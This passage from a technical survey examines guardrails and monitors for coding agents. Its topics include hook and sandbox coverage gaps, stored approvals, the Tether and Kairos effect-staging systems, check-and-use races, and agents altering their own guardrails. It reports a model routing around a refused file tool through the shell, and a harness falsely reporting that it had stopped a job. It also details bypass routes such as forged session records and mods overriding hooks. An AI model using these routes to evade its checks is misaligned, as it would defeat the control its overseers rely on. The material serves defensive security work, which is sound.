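| The tool dispatcher, where the harness receives calls | Calls to built-in tools and extension servers | Actions of programs after they start, and effects without a tool call |
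| A proxy to the tool servers | Calls to those servers, and their results | Built-in tools, such as a shell, and direct connections |
| The operating system | File and network access by processes inside the boundary | Processes outside it, and what a remote service does with a permitted request |

Checks placed lower in the system generally cover more routes but have less context. A hook at the dispatcher receives the tool's name and arguments, and may have access to the conversation. The operating system can detect that a process opened a file, but not whether the user wanted it to. A builder who needs to judge the purpose of an action therefore still needs a check near the dispatcher, with a sandbox underneath for effects the dispatcher cannot observe.

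Li and colleagues assessed published defences against Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the system prompt failed all three, while hooks and host sandboxes received full marks for being impossible to bypass. However, Li and colleagues note that an outside check is impossible to bypass only on the path it covers. In Claude Code, for instance, hooks run before every tool except the one that ends the conversation, but they do not cover what a test runner does once it starts.

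### Tests on three coding agents

The same study provides the most detailed evidence about routes that guardrails don't cover. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, in 19 areas such as files, networking and identity, and looked for the counterpart of each in coding agents. Because they started from textbooks, they could record protections that agents lack entirely, which a list of known attacks could miss.

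| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over intact | 11 | Works in essentially the same way |
| Degraded | 26 | Present, but fails if the model disobeys or the agent takes a route without the check |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists, but works differently |

Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections: hooks, separate address spaces, virtualisation and sandboxing. All four sit at the boundary between the agent and the host computer. Nine of the missing mechanisms involve files and five involve networking.

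These counts measure how far an agent differs from an operating system, not how risky it is, because some missing mechanisms matter little to a short coding session. For 84 of the 116, the verdict rests on Li and colleagues' analysis of documentation and design, without an experiment or a cited measurement.

They then ran thirteen experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run began in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's behaviour. In others, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the actions, usually with five runs per condition. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven, and changed two from missing to degraded.

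| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the project, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Shell writes outside the project, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Built-in fetch tool requests an internal host | Host checked | No such tool | Host checked |
| Shell requests an internal host | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Model reached the internal host | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

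Bypass mode switches off the usual permission checks, so the second row does not describe normal use of every product. Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt still held in the default mode and the mode that accepts edits. Gemini CLI's file tool refused the write even in bypass mode, but its shell performed it. When the model chose the actions, with no attacker involved, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. A refusal by one tool can therefore send an ordinary agent to a less protected route, and the average miss rate calculated from its first attempts will be too low.

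Claude Code's zero in the last row could also mislead an auditor. The model never tried to reach the internal host, although the scripted run showed it could have. Similarly, in 99 valid runs the model preserved a file change that someone else made while it was working, even though most of the write routes had no check for such changes. Scripted tests are better for filling in the matrix because they do not depend on the model's choices.

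Other experiments tested routes that outlast a single call:

- **Subagents.** A subagent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could, in all 45 runs. Delegating a task did not reduce the agent's authority.
- **Background jobs.** Claude Code reported that it had stopped a job while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its job correctly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one.
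- **Scheduled tasks.** A task saved in Claude Code was still there after the session resumed, but did not start within 200 seconds in a non-interactive run. The earlier permission mode did not carry over.
- **Saved sessions.** All three products loaded a forged record as a user message when they resumed a session, in 24 of 24 runs. They ignored records in the wrong format.
- **Notes.** Text that an agent wrote to a memory file became part of its input in later sessions. Deleting the file left a copy in the session transcript.
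- **Neighbouring processes.** A program could read the environment variables of another program belonging to the same user, which may include access keys.

Forging a session record requires write access to the user's files, so the main remedy is to protect the guardrail's own state. The result also shows that a resumed session can contain instructions that no user gave, which matters when auditing the routes by which the agent can act.

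Li and colleagues sent five kinds of failed reply, including malformed text and a dropped connection, to the model-based reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both tools blocked the action for all five kinds, after one to three minutes of retries. These reviewers fail closed, but only for actions that the harness sends to them.

The study tests whether a boundary holds, not how often attacks succeed. Li and colleagues covered three products in non-interactive use and chose the mechanisms instead of sampling them. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The scripted results are stronger evidence about the tested versions, because the same tool call goes through the same code each time.

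### Gaps that vendors document

Some product manuals describe routes that the guardrails don't cover. Anthropic warns that rules for Claude Code's fetch tool do not prevent network access if the agent can use the shell, because a shell command can start another program that connects to any address. It suggests blocking common download programs and adding a sandbox network list where the restriction must hold.

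Claude Code accepts a rule that denies its search tool access to a directory, but never checks searches against that rule. The developer has to write a rule that denies reading the directory instead. Even that rule misses a shell search run from inside the directory, because the command does not name the protected file. A developer who reads only the settings file would think both kinds of search were blocked.

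Claude Code handles one renamed tool more carefully. In Cowork sessions in Anthropic's desktop app, shell commands go through an MCP tool with a different name. A rule that denies the whole shell tool still applies to this MCP tool, but it isn't covered by rules that allow shell commands.

An add-on can override a check's decision after the check has run. Claude Code lets users install mods, some of which answer permission requests after the hooks have finished. On a computer without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook blocked. The audit should therefore continue after the check and trace each route to the point where the action runs.

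Cursor's hook coverage depends on where the agent runs. Its cloud agents sometimes start with read-only turns in which hooks do not run. Cursor's documentation also lists hooks that cloud agents never run, including hooks in a user's home directory, hooks that ask a language model for a verdict, and the dedicated hook for MCP calls. A developer who tests a guardrail on a laptop could lose part of it by sending the same task to the cloud. The general hook that runs before any tool call, including MCP calls, does work in the cloud once the agent has a writable environment.

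Inline code completion is another route. Cursor's completion feature, Tab, uses its own hooks. The hook for its edits runs only after the edit, so it can record or repair a change but not prevent it.

Filters can create gaps inside a covered route. Cursor lets a developer run a hook only when a command's text matches a pattern. The example in its documentation matches the names of three network programs, so a command that reaches the network in another way does not start the hook. Setting `failClosed` to true would not help, because no hook has failed. For a security policy, it is safer to run the hook for every command and have its code quickly return "allow" for irrelevant ones.

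Undo features can also miss some routes. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code's checkpoints do not undo changes made through the shell or symbolic links, or most edits by subagents. Builders should not rely on a checkpoint to repair damage done through a route it does not record.

### Stored approvals

A stored approval can let an agent act without a person's review. When a user approves `npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code can save a rule for `npm test *` in the repository's local settings. The rule applies to future sessions throughout the repository, including subdirectories and additional working copies. Approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

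Claude Code offers permanent approval only if the prompt can show everything the new rule will allow. This helps the user understand the text of the rule, but not what an approved test command will do after the agent edits the tests.

If a user permanently approves a combined command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five. A later session can then run any of those parts in a new combination.

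Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It said 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which it described as essentially equivalent in practice. An interpreter can run any program the agent writes, so allowing the interpreter allows almost everything.

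The second pair of figures can be read in two ways. If both are shares of all active users, about 97% of those who created a shell rule gave the agent something close to full access. If they are shares of the people who created a rule, about 24% of all active users gave the agent that much access. Either figure is large enough that an auditor should inspect the saved rules before trusting any prompt. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command.

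Claude Code's auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, so commands that match them go to the classifier. Commands that match narrower allow rules still skip it. The broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a developer who tests in auto mode learns little about their protection in manual mode.

Auditors can add a row for each stored rule and record which checks still run when the rule matches. In Claude Code, hooks run before the permission prompt, and a matching deny rule overrides an allow rule. A company can therefore put an essential restriction in a hook or a managed deny rule so that a developer's saved approval does not bypass it. Deleting broad allow rules and giving new ones an expiry date would reduce the problem further.

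### Two monitors that assume a single path

Two research systems from 2026 put a monitor between the model and its tools. Both can block calls that reach the monitor, but their claims depend on how completely the builder routes the agent's actions through it.

ARM, the proxy for MCP servers presented in *Causality Laundering*, records tool calls, their results and denied calls in a graph. It gives each piece of data one of five trust levels, from tool descriptions at the bottom to system instructions at the top. A call *c* inherits the lowest trust level τ among all the data *u* on which it depends, directly or indirectly:

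*T*(*c*) = min τ(*u*)

ARM denies the call if *T*(*c*) falls below a set threshold. This catches an untrusted email even when another tool summarises it before the agent acts on it. ARM can also assign different trust levels to fields in one result, such as a higher level for a contact's name than for the email address beside it.

ARM's graph includes denied calls because a refusal can reveal information. For example, an agent that is denied access to a protected file learns that the file exists, and could disclose this in an email that contains none of the file's contents. ARM therefore links each denied call to the next call, and blocks any call that has such a link.

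In three hand-built scenarios, ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simpler version without the graph blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. The tests show that the graph adds useful information but do not measure how often ARM would interrupt legitimate work. If implemented exactly as published, ARM's algorithm would also treat the second blocked call as a new denial and link it to the third, so one refusal could stop the rest of a session. Even a milder version would interfere with the safer alternatives that OpenAI's researchers found Codex chose after more than half of its denials.

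ARM provides complete mediation only if the agent has no other path to the tools, which the paper calls an operational assumption that code alone cannot guarantee. In a coding agent with a built-in shell, the assumption fails unless the builder removes the shell or sends its calls through the proxy. Even then, an approved program can open its own network connections without making another tool call.

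*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) instead places the check inside the client software. AEGIS patches the libraries a program uses to communicate with a model, and supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. When a model's response contains a tool call, the patched library pauses the program and sends the call to a separate gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, and applies the policy. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review.

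AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that its developers assembled. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled an attack pattern. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, the true miss rate could be about 6%. The suite consists of known techniques, so the rate for new ones could be higher.

The paper's threat model excludes calls issued outside the patched client, despite the subtitle "No Tool Call Left Unchecked". A program could make such calls by contacting a model directly, using a library that AEGIS does not recognise, or letting a tool start a script that calls another service. The reported miss rate applies only to calls that enter the gateway. In the earlier notation, Yuan and colleagues estimated *m*<sub>r</sub> for one route, and a builder still has to find the other routes.

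Patching a library is a convenient way to add a check to existing software because the developer can install it with two lines of code. A proxy takes more configuration but can run in a separate process. Both systems assume that every tool call goes through the gateway, and the builder can make that assumption safer by keeping the tools' credentials there. Remote services will then refuse an agent that bypasses the gateway, but this does not protect local files that the agent's process can already open.

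### Finding missing checks in code

Operating-system developers have faced the same difficulty in placing checks. Linux Security Modules is a framework of hooks in the Linux kernel that let a security module decide whether an operation may proceed. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang explained in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002) that checks inside the kernel have security and performance advantages over checks at the system-call boundary. But it is harder to verify that the hooks cover every sensitive operation, so the three researchers built tools to look for missing checks while the kernel ran. Such tools can find a gap only on routes that the test programs exercise.

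Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, examined the source code instead. They observed that developers had put much effort into the security modules' interfaces and little into verifying where the hooks were. They used CQUAL, a tool that adds labels to the types in a program, to distinguish kernel objects that a hook has checked from those it has not. If an unchecked object can reach an operation that requires a checked one, the tool reports an error.

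An agent harness could use the same idea. Every function that writes a file or opens a connection would require an approval object that only the guardrail can create. If a developer added a new tool without calling the guardrail, the code would fail to compile or fail a type check. This would cover the harness's own functions, including untested tools, but not a separate program that the shell starts.

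Even a careful count of checked paths can be wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway in the kernel of Anima OS, an operating system for agents. Its author first claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system went through a check, but withdrew the claim after rebuilding the test to list every reachable synchronous path and the mechanism, if any, that checked it. The new test found 59 paths, of which 43 had a check. Coverage was complete for the MCP tools and the functions that the system offers directly to agents, but the interface through which ordinary programs request kernel services still had six known gaps.

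The revised claim is more useful to a buyer because it lists the covered interfaces and the remaining gaps. It is based on one startup of one version of the system. A new tool or interface can add another path, so a builder should repeat the enumeration for each release and investigate any path without a check.

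## Checking effects instead of command text

A harness can confine a command, observe its effects and release them only if the policy allows, instead of predicting what the command will do. Coding agents already ship with operating-system sandboxes for confinement. Two research systems from late 2026, Tether and Kairos, add observation and delayed release.

### What a sandbox enforces

A sandbox limits a running process, regardless of the command text that started it. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, the system's built-in framework for restricting programs. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of files and the network. The limits apply to every program the process starts, so the test code that `npm test` runs has the same limits as `npm`.

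Codex turns its sandbox on by default, which limits commands to writing in the workspace and blocks network access, according to OpenAI. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Anthropic's documentation says, commands can write only to the project, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested host against an allow list that starts empty. Sandboxed commands can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks those paths.

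Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` is true. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also ask to retry it outside. In manual mode the user decides, but an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. A developer who wrote the rule assuming the command would run in the sandbox may not expect this. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.

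Even a sandbox that never fails can enforce only what its lists can express. If the lists allow a command to read a company's inventory and to contact GitHub, they cannot also forbid it from sending the inventory to GitHub, because that rule would depend on where the data in the request came from.

Host lists are also coarse, because allowing `github.com` allows access to an attacker's repositories as well as the project's own. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program might use a permitted name to reach a different host. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) allows expected hosts, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This limits where data can go, but it does not control what data is sent to an allowed host.

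### How Tether stages a command

Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed Tether to enforce rules about where data came from. It handles each shell command in five steps:

1. Tether places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but everything it writes goes into the layer. This technique is called copy-on-write.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, for example to open a file, start a process or send data.
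3. Tether translates these calls into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether records a flow from the first to the second, even if the bytes have nothing to do with each other.
4. A local proxy holds each outgoing request while the policy engine checks the actions so far. The proxy then forwards or drops the request.
5. When the command ends, Tether either commits the layer, which applies the changes to the real files, or discards it.

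Tether can hold a command's file changes until the command ends, but it often can't hold network requests, because the program needs the reply before it can continue. If a command sends a permitted request and then tries something forbidden, Tether can discard the file changes but cannot undo the request.

### One upload allowed, then denied

Suppose an agent may send status reports to GitHub but must not send the inventory file `data/servers.csv`. Tether gives every file a label from an ordered set, here Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public. The agent then runs three commands:

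| Command | Inferred action | Report's label when checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload from the report to GitHub | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from the inventory to the report | Public, then Sensitive after the copy | Allow |
| Upload the report again | Upload from the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Deny |

The two upload commands have identical text, so no rule about the text could allow one and deny the other. A sandbox list would also treat them alike, because both use the same file and host.

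Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far. Write σ(*f*) for the label of file *f* and *T* for the context label. Leaving out a term for the label of the destination directory, the main rules are:

Read *f*: *T* becomes max(*T*, σ(*f*))

Write *f*: σ(*f*) becomes max(σ(*f*), *T*)

Copy *f* to *g*: σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*)

Upload *f* to an outside host: allow only if max(*T*, σ(*f*)) = Public

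Copying data does not change *T* because the data never reaches the model, so the agent can copy the inventory and still upload an unrelated public file. But if it prints the inventory, *T* rises to Sensitive. These rules never lower *T* again, so the agent can no longer upload even a harmless report. Allowing that upload would require a rule for declassifying data, which Sistla and colleagues say they could add but did not need for their tests.

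Labels are more compact than rules about past events. Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, can search a log for a copy followed by an upload, but longer chains of copies need more patterns. With *m* ways to copy a file and chains of up to *k* copies, a complete policy needs *m* + *m*² + … + *m*<sup>k</sup> patterns. Five ways to copy and chains of up to three copies require 155 patterns. One broad rule could block uploads of every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block uploads of copied public templates. Tether needs one rule for chains of any length because each copy keeps its label.

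### What Tether proves

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language inside the proof assistant Lean, so the policy that the monitor runs is the same one that the proofs describe. They proved four properties of the policy engine:

- Adding permissive rules cannot override a denial.
- No local rule can bypass a policy that another policy requires.
- The order of the rules does not affect the verdict.
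- A denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy used in their tests. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. Only two actions can raise *T*, reading a file and receiving network data, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. If *T* is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, it is still at most Sensitive afterwards, and by induction this holds for any number of actions. Lean checks every step of the proofs, so their validity doesn't depend on the language model that wrote them.

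The proofs concern abstract actions, so they hold for real commands only if Tether translates system calls correctly. If the tracer misses a copy, the engine will apply its rules to the wrong label. To look for such errors, Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations with known correct verdicts, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen mechanism and compared the results. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat Tether in ten tasks. Gemini's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed gaps, one of which involved hard links (additional names for the same file).

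### What Tether blocked and what fell out of scope

The main test replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Each contains ordinary system administration or software tasks, some with an added harmful goal. Sistla and colleagues gave the same runs to an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: harmless runs blocked |
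|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Fifty of Tether's 74 false positives were unrequested edits to protected files, and seven were requests to undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 denials as correct and suggest that Tether could prompt the user instead. The other 17 came from commands such as a recursive text search, which opens every file in a directory, including secret ones. Tether cannot determine from system calls whether the program used what it read.

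The 100% figure covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and had effects that Tether models. Among the other runs that Sistla and colleagues could replay faithfully, they found two kinds of problem:

| Reason a run fell out of scope | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| The harm lies in the meaning of an otherwise permitted change | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| The run uses background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

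The paper reports percentages without the underlying counts. If all four percentages refer to the replayable attacks, Tether fully modelled only about 35% of those attacks in MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% in LinuxArena. Sistla and colleagues also excluded runs that needed services they could not emulate.

Tether can intercept the second group by forbidding all background processes and database connections, but that would make it useless for many ordinary server tasks. The false-positive rates above do not include this stricter policy. The 100% result therefore covers only the attacks that Tether can model.

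The comparison with auto mode also favours Tether because it leaves out attacks that can only be detected by judging content, which a language model can attempt and Tether cannot. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so the false-positive rates could be higher on new tasks. The replay is also limited because a recorded agent cannot respond to a denial by finding an acceptable alternative or another attack.

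### How Kairos delays the decision

Kairos puts the whole agent, including its tools, inside a small virtual machine. The monitor runs outside it and controls three channels: files, the network and the user's terminal. A file tool and an agent-written script produce the same kinds of event at this boundary, so the monitor does not need to distinguish between them.

*Kairos* states three guarantees. Every effect that leaves the machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside can observe a refused effect. These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, but they assume the agent has no other channel, the host and monitor work correctly, and the model provider does not cooperate with the attacker. The last assumption is necessary because the agent must send its context to the provider.

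The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. Suppose an online setup guide tells the agent to install a script that Git will run before every commit. Many projects use such scripts legitimately, so installing one is not by itself evidence of an attack. Kairos holds the write in a staging layer and lets the agent continue as though the write had succeeded. When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to another computer. Kairos blocks the request and, based on this evidence, also discards the script.

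How long Kairos can delay a decision depends on the effect. It can stage a file write until the end of the task. It can hold a request that changes something remotely and give the agent a placeholder reply. For a request that fetches data, the agent needs the real reply, so Kairos has to decide before sending it.

The policy first refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It then checks whether the values that control the effect, such as a recipient or web address, came from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. If both checks pass, the policy allows the effect. Otherwise it asks an "oracle", which can be a person or a language model, to decide. A failed call or unreadable reply counts as a refusal, so the oracle fails closed.

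On AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark with 629 attack cases, Kairos lowered the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Agents completed 85.1% of harmless tasks with it and 82.7% without it. When Kairos refused every unclear effect instead of deferring it and asking the oracle, completion fell by about half, to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security.

Attackers did better on another benchmark, AutoDojo, where they adapted their text to the defence. With Kairos, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that succeeded against Kairos came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle treated the attacker's instructions in that document as the user's.

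None of these attacks crossed the real boundary, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory. The researchers connected Kairos through an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event. The results therefore measure how well the policy and oracle decide, not whether the virtual machine confines a hostile agent.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Tether | Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Each shell command | The whole agent |
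| What the monitor observes | System calls and network requests | File operations and requests that cross the boundary |
| How it follows data | Labels on files and on the agent's context | Text that matches values the agent read earlier |
| Unclear cases | The policy decides alone | A person or model decides |
| Main test | Replayed terminal sessions | Simulated tools |
| Reported cost | Significant slowdown from tracing, with no figure | About 1.9 ms per file operation, 1.2 ms per request and 17.7% more tokens on harmless tasks |

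The 100% and 2.7% figures are not comparable, because the benchmarks contain different attacks and Tether's excludes the attacks it cannot model.

How each system tracks data matters most when an agent is hostile. Kairos compares text, ignoring spaces and capitalisation. If a program compresses or encodes the inventory before sending it out, the text no longer matches, and Kairos may release it as harmless data. The paper therefore assumes that an injected agent does not disguise values. Tether does not need this assumption for commands it can trace, because it labels the output of any process that has read the inventory, however the process changed the data.

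Kairos covers more than Tether. Tether's tracing stops when the foreground command ends, so it has to block background processes or lose track of them. In Kairos, a background process stays inside the virtual machine and can reach the outside only through the monitor. A builder could combine the two by running Tether's tracing inside a virtual machine like the one Kairos uses, but the tracer would then need protection from the agent, since both would run in the same machine.

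### Races between check and use

Both systems build on decades of work on system-call interposition, in which a security tool intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and allows or denies them. Several earlier tools failed because the kernel acted on something different from what they had checked.

Watson showed in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) that such tools only appear to meet Anderson's requirements. A file name is usually stored in the program's memory. The tool copies and checks it, and the kernel later copies it again to carry out the request. Between the two copies, another part of the program can change the name, so that the kernel opens a file the tool never approved. Watson found at least one flaw of this general kind in 16 of the 23 wrappers shipped with one toolkit, and every attempt to exploit the races he tested succeeded. One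 tool was as easy to attack as another whose gap between copies was more than six times longer.

The same timing problem can corrupt an audit log if the tool records one name and the kernel uses another. It can also undo a correction if the program changes a value after the tool has replaced it with a safe one.

Staging removes the race for the effects it holds. The monitor examines a write that has already happened in the disposable layer, rather than a description of a future write, and then commits that layer. Similarly, a proxy can forward the same request it checked. Staging works only if nothing can change the layer between the check and the commit, so Tether pauses background processes first. A builder should also confirm that the original files have not changed in the meantime, or the commit could overwrite a user's edit.

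Staging alone does not fix the audit race. Tether's current tracer, the standard Linux tool strace, reads file names from the program's memory, much as the older tools did. The disposable layer independently shows which files changed, but only the trace shows which files a process read. If a program could falsify those read records, the changed files would get the wrong labels. Kairos avoids this problem for files because a process on the host carries out each operation itself, using the request it received.

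Host names have a similar weakness. Codex checks that an allowed name does not resolve to a private address, but a hostile name server could return a different address when the connection opens. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and that a complete fix would require connecting to the exact address Codex checked.

### Duplicated state and indirect routes

A second lesson comes from Janus, a sandbox that relied on interposition. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes how Janus kept its own record of each network connection's type. Janus missed a system call that could change which connection a number referred to, so the record became wrong and Janus approved forbidden operations. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code, and several people reviewed it over the following years without noticing the error. Janus had a similar problem when it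 tried to resolve file names itself. The solution in both cases was to ask the kernel, and Garfinkel advised builders to avoid copying the kernel's state or code.

Tether has to go against this advice. To follow data, it reconstructs which processes started which others, which files each has open, and how data moves between them. The kernel keeps the first two but doesn't record where a file's contents came from, so Tether cannot read the labels from the kernel. Staging does not prevent errors in this reconstruction, such as the missed hard links. Randomised tests are a sensible response because they exercise many mechanisms that a reviewer could overlook. Kairos reconstructs less, but has less information about where data came from.

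Garfinkel also warned about indirect routes, in which a confined program acts through an unconfined one. Today's sandboxes still have this problem. Claude Code's extension servers and hooks run outside its sandbox with the user's full access. Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed command with access to the control socket of Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively has access to the host. A disposable file layer does not help, because the unconfined program makes its changes outside that layer. The builder has to put that program inside the boundary or block the connection to it.

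### What staging cannot hold back

Remote services do not take part in the commit, so discarding local files will not reverse a payment or message that has already left the proxy. A monitor can hold such a request, but the agent may need the reply to continue. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness under attack, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. After Kairos discards an effect, the placeholder reply stays in the agent's context, so Kairos has to tell the agent that the effect never happened.

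Encryption limits what the proxy can check. Tether's prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the services its developers emulated. For other encrypted requests, it can apply rules about the host and the files the sending process has read, but not about the content. Kairos decrypts traffic by installing its own certificate in the virtual machine. Even a decrypted request does not show everything the remote service will do with it.

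Both systems' data-flow checks also miss harm that lies only in the meaning of the content. If a user asks for a change to a login function and the agent adds a hidden flaw, Tether would commit the change because the agent has written an expected file in an expected place. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model to classify such changes, but the guarantee would then depend on the model classifying them correctly. Kairos already uses a model for deferred effects, but its policy would release this write without consulting the model if the values came from trusted sources.

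The delay from checking effects depends on the workload. Kairos adds an average of 1.9 milliseconds per file operation, which is short compared with the time a model takes to choose an action. At that average, though, an installation with 100,000 file operations would take over three minutes longer. The measurement included forced writes to disk, so the delay for ordinary reads may be shorter. Tether's tracing slowed the experiments significantly, and its developers propose replacing strace with a faster mechanism. A slow monitor also needs a rule for handling timeouts. In the Tether tests, Sistla and colleagues scored timeouts as fail-open. This did not affect the attack results, because the only attack run that timed out did so after Tether had blocked the attack. To keep the guarantee, a deployed system would have to stop the command when a timeout occurs.

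Finally, observing effects requires more trusted software than checking text. Tether's trusted computing base includes the operating-system kernel, the tracer, the file layer, the proxy, the code that infers abstract actions, and Lean's compiler and runtime. Kairos relies on its virtual machine software, monitor and host. The Linux kernel is far larger than the supervisor that Anderson judged too big to analyse. An ordinary sandbox already depends on the kernel, but the tracer, file layer and proxy could introduce new mistakes, and Tether's proofs don't cover these components.

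## Keeping the agent from altering its guardrail

The more software a guardrail relies on, the more there is for an agent to tamper with. Anderson's tamperproof requirement is hard to meet for a coding agent because it writes files and runs programs under its user's account. Operating systems mostly grant access by account, so an agent without a sandbox can change almost anything its user can, including the guardrail's files.

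### What tamperproof means for an agent

Let *D* be everything that can affect a verdict, such as the check's code, its rules and the clock it reads. Let *W* be everything the agent can change, either directly or through a program it starts. A guardrail is tamperproof if the two overlap only in the action under review:

*D* ∩ *W* = {the proposed call and the objects it names}

Suppose the rules are in a project file, and one of them denies edits to that file. The file tool enforces that rule, but the developer has also allowed `npm test`. The test code, which the agent may have written, runs under the same account and can change the file, so the rules are still in *W*. A guardrail can't fully protect itself with its own rules, so the operating system has to stop the agent's programs from changing the files that hold them.

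An agent can also disable a check by breaking it. If it deletes a hook's program and the harness fails open, later calls run unchecked. A harness that fails closed would block those calls, but failing closed doesn't help if the agent replaces the program with one that always returns "allow".

The record of past decisions needs protection too. It usually doesn't affect the next verdict, but without a reliable record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the check was working.

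| What to protect | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration | Project settings, with the check inside the agent's process | Centrally managed settings, with the check under another account | Administration, and less freedom for developers |
| Inputs | Transcript, time and environment that the agent can influence | Facts that the harness collects itself | Engineering work and lost context |
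| Record of decisions | A local file | An append-only log on another computer | Private data leaves the machine |

### Project settings and managed settings

Project settings are convenient because a team can keep them in version control with the code, but the agent works in the same directory. A reviewer can see in version control that a rule changed, though possibly only after the change has taken effect. Cursor automatically reloads its hook files when they change, so an agent's edit can alter the checks during the same session.

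Claude Code and Cursor both let an administrator set rules above the project level.

| | Claude Code permission rules | Cursor hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Levels an administrator controls | Managed settings | Enterprise hooks, then team hooks |
| Levels a developer can edit | Project and user settings, command-line options | Project hooks, then user hooks |
| Two levels disagree about a call | A deny at any level wins | The higher level's answer wins |

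Allow rules cannot override deny rules in Claude Code, so an agent would have to remove a deny rule from the file that contains it. It cannot do that if an administrator put the rule in a managed file that the agent's account can't write to. The managed option `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in any settings other than managed ones, so allow rules that an agent adds to the project have no effect. The developer's own harmless allow rules are ignored too, so developers have to ask an administrator for each exception or answer more prompts.

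Other Claude Code settings follow a simple order of precedence, in which the repository's settings override the user's. Anthropic warns that if a developer turns off all hooks in their user settings, the repository's settings may turn them back on. An agent that can edit the repository can therefore override its user on these settings.

Cursor runs the matching hooks from every level and merges their responses. According to its documentation, an enterprise hook that allows a call would override a project hook that denies it. An administrator's hook should therefore return "allow" only when the administrator intends that decision to be final. Cursor sends team hooks to members' computers every thirty minutes, so an urgent correction may not arrive immediately. Companies can instead install enterprise hooks with their own device-management software, but they must then maintain the files and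 their permissions themselves.

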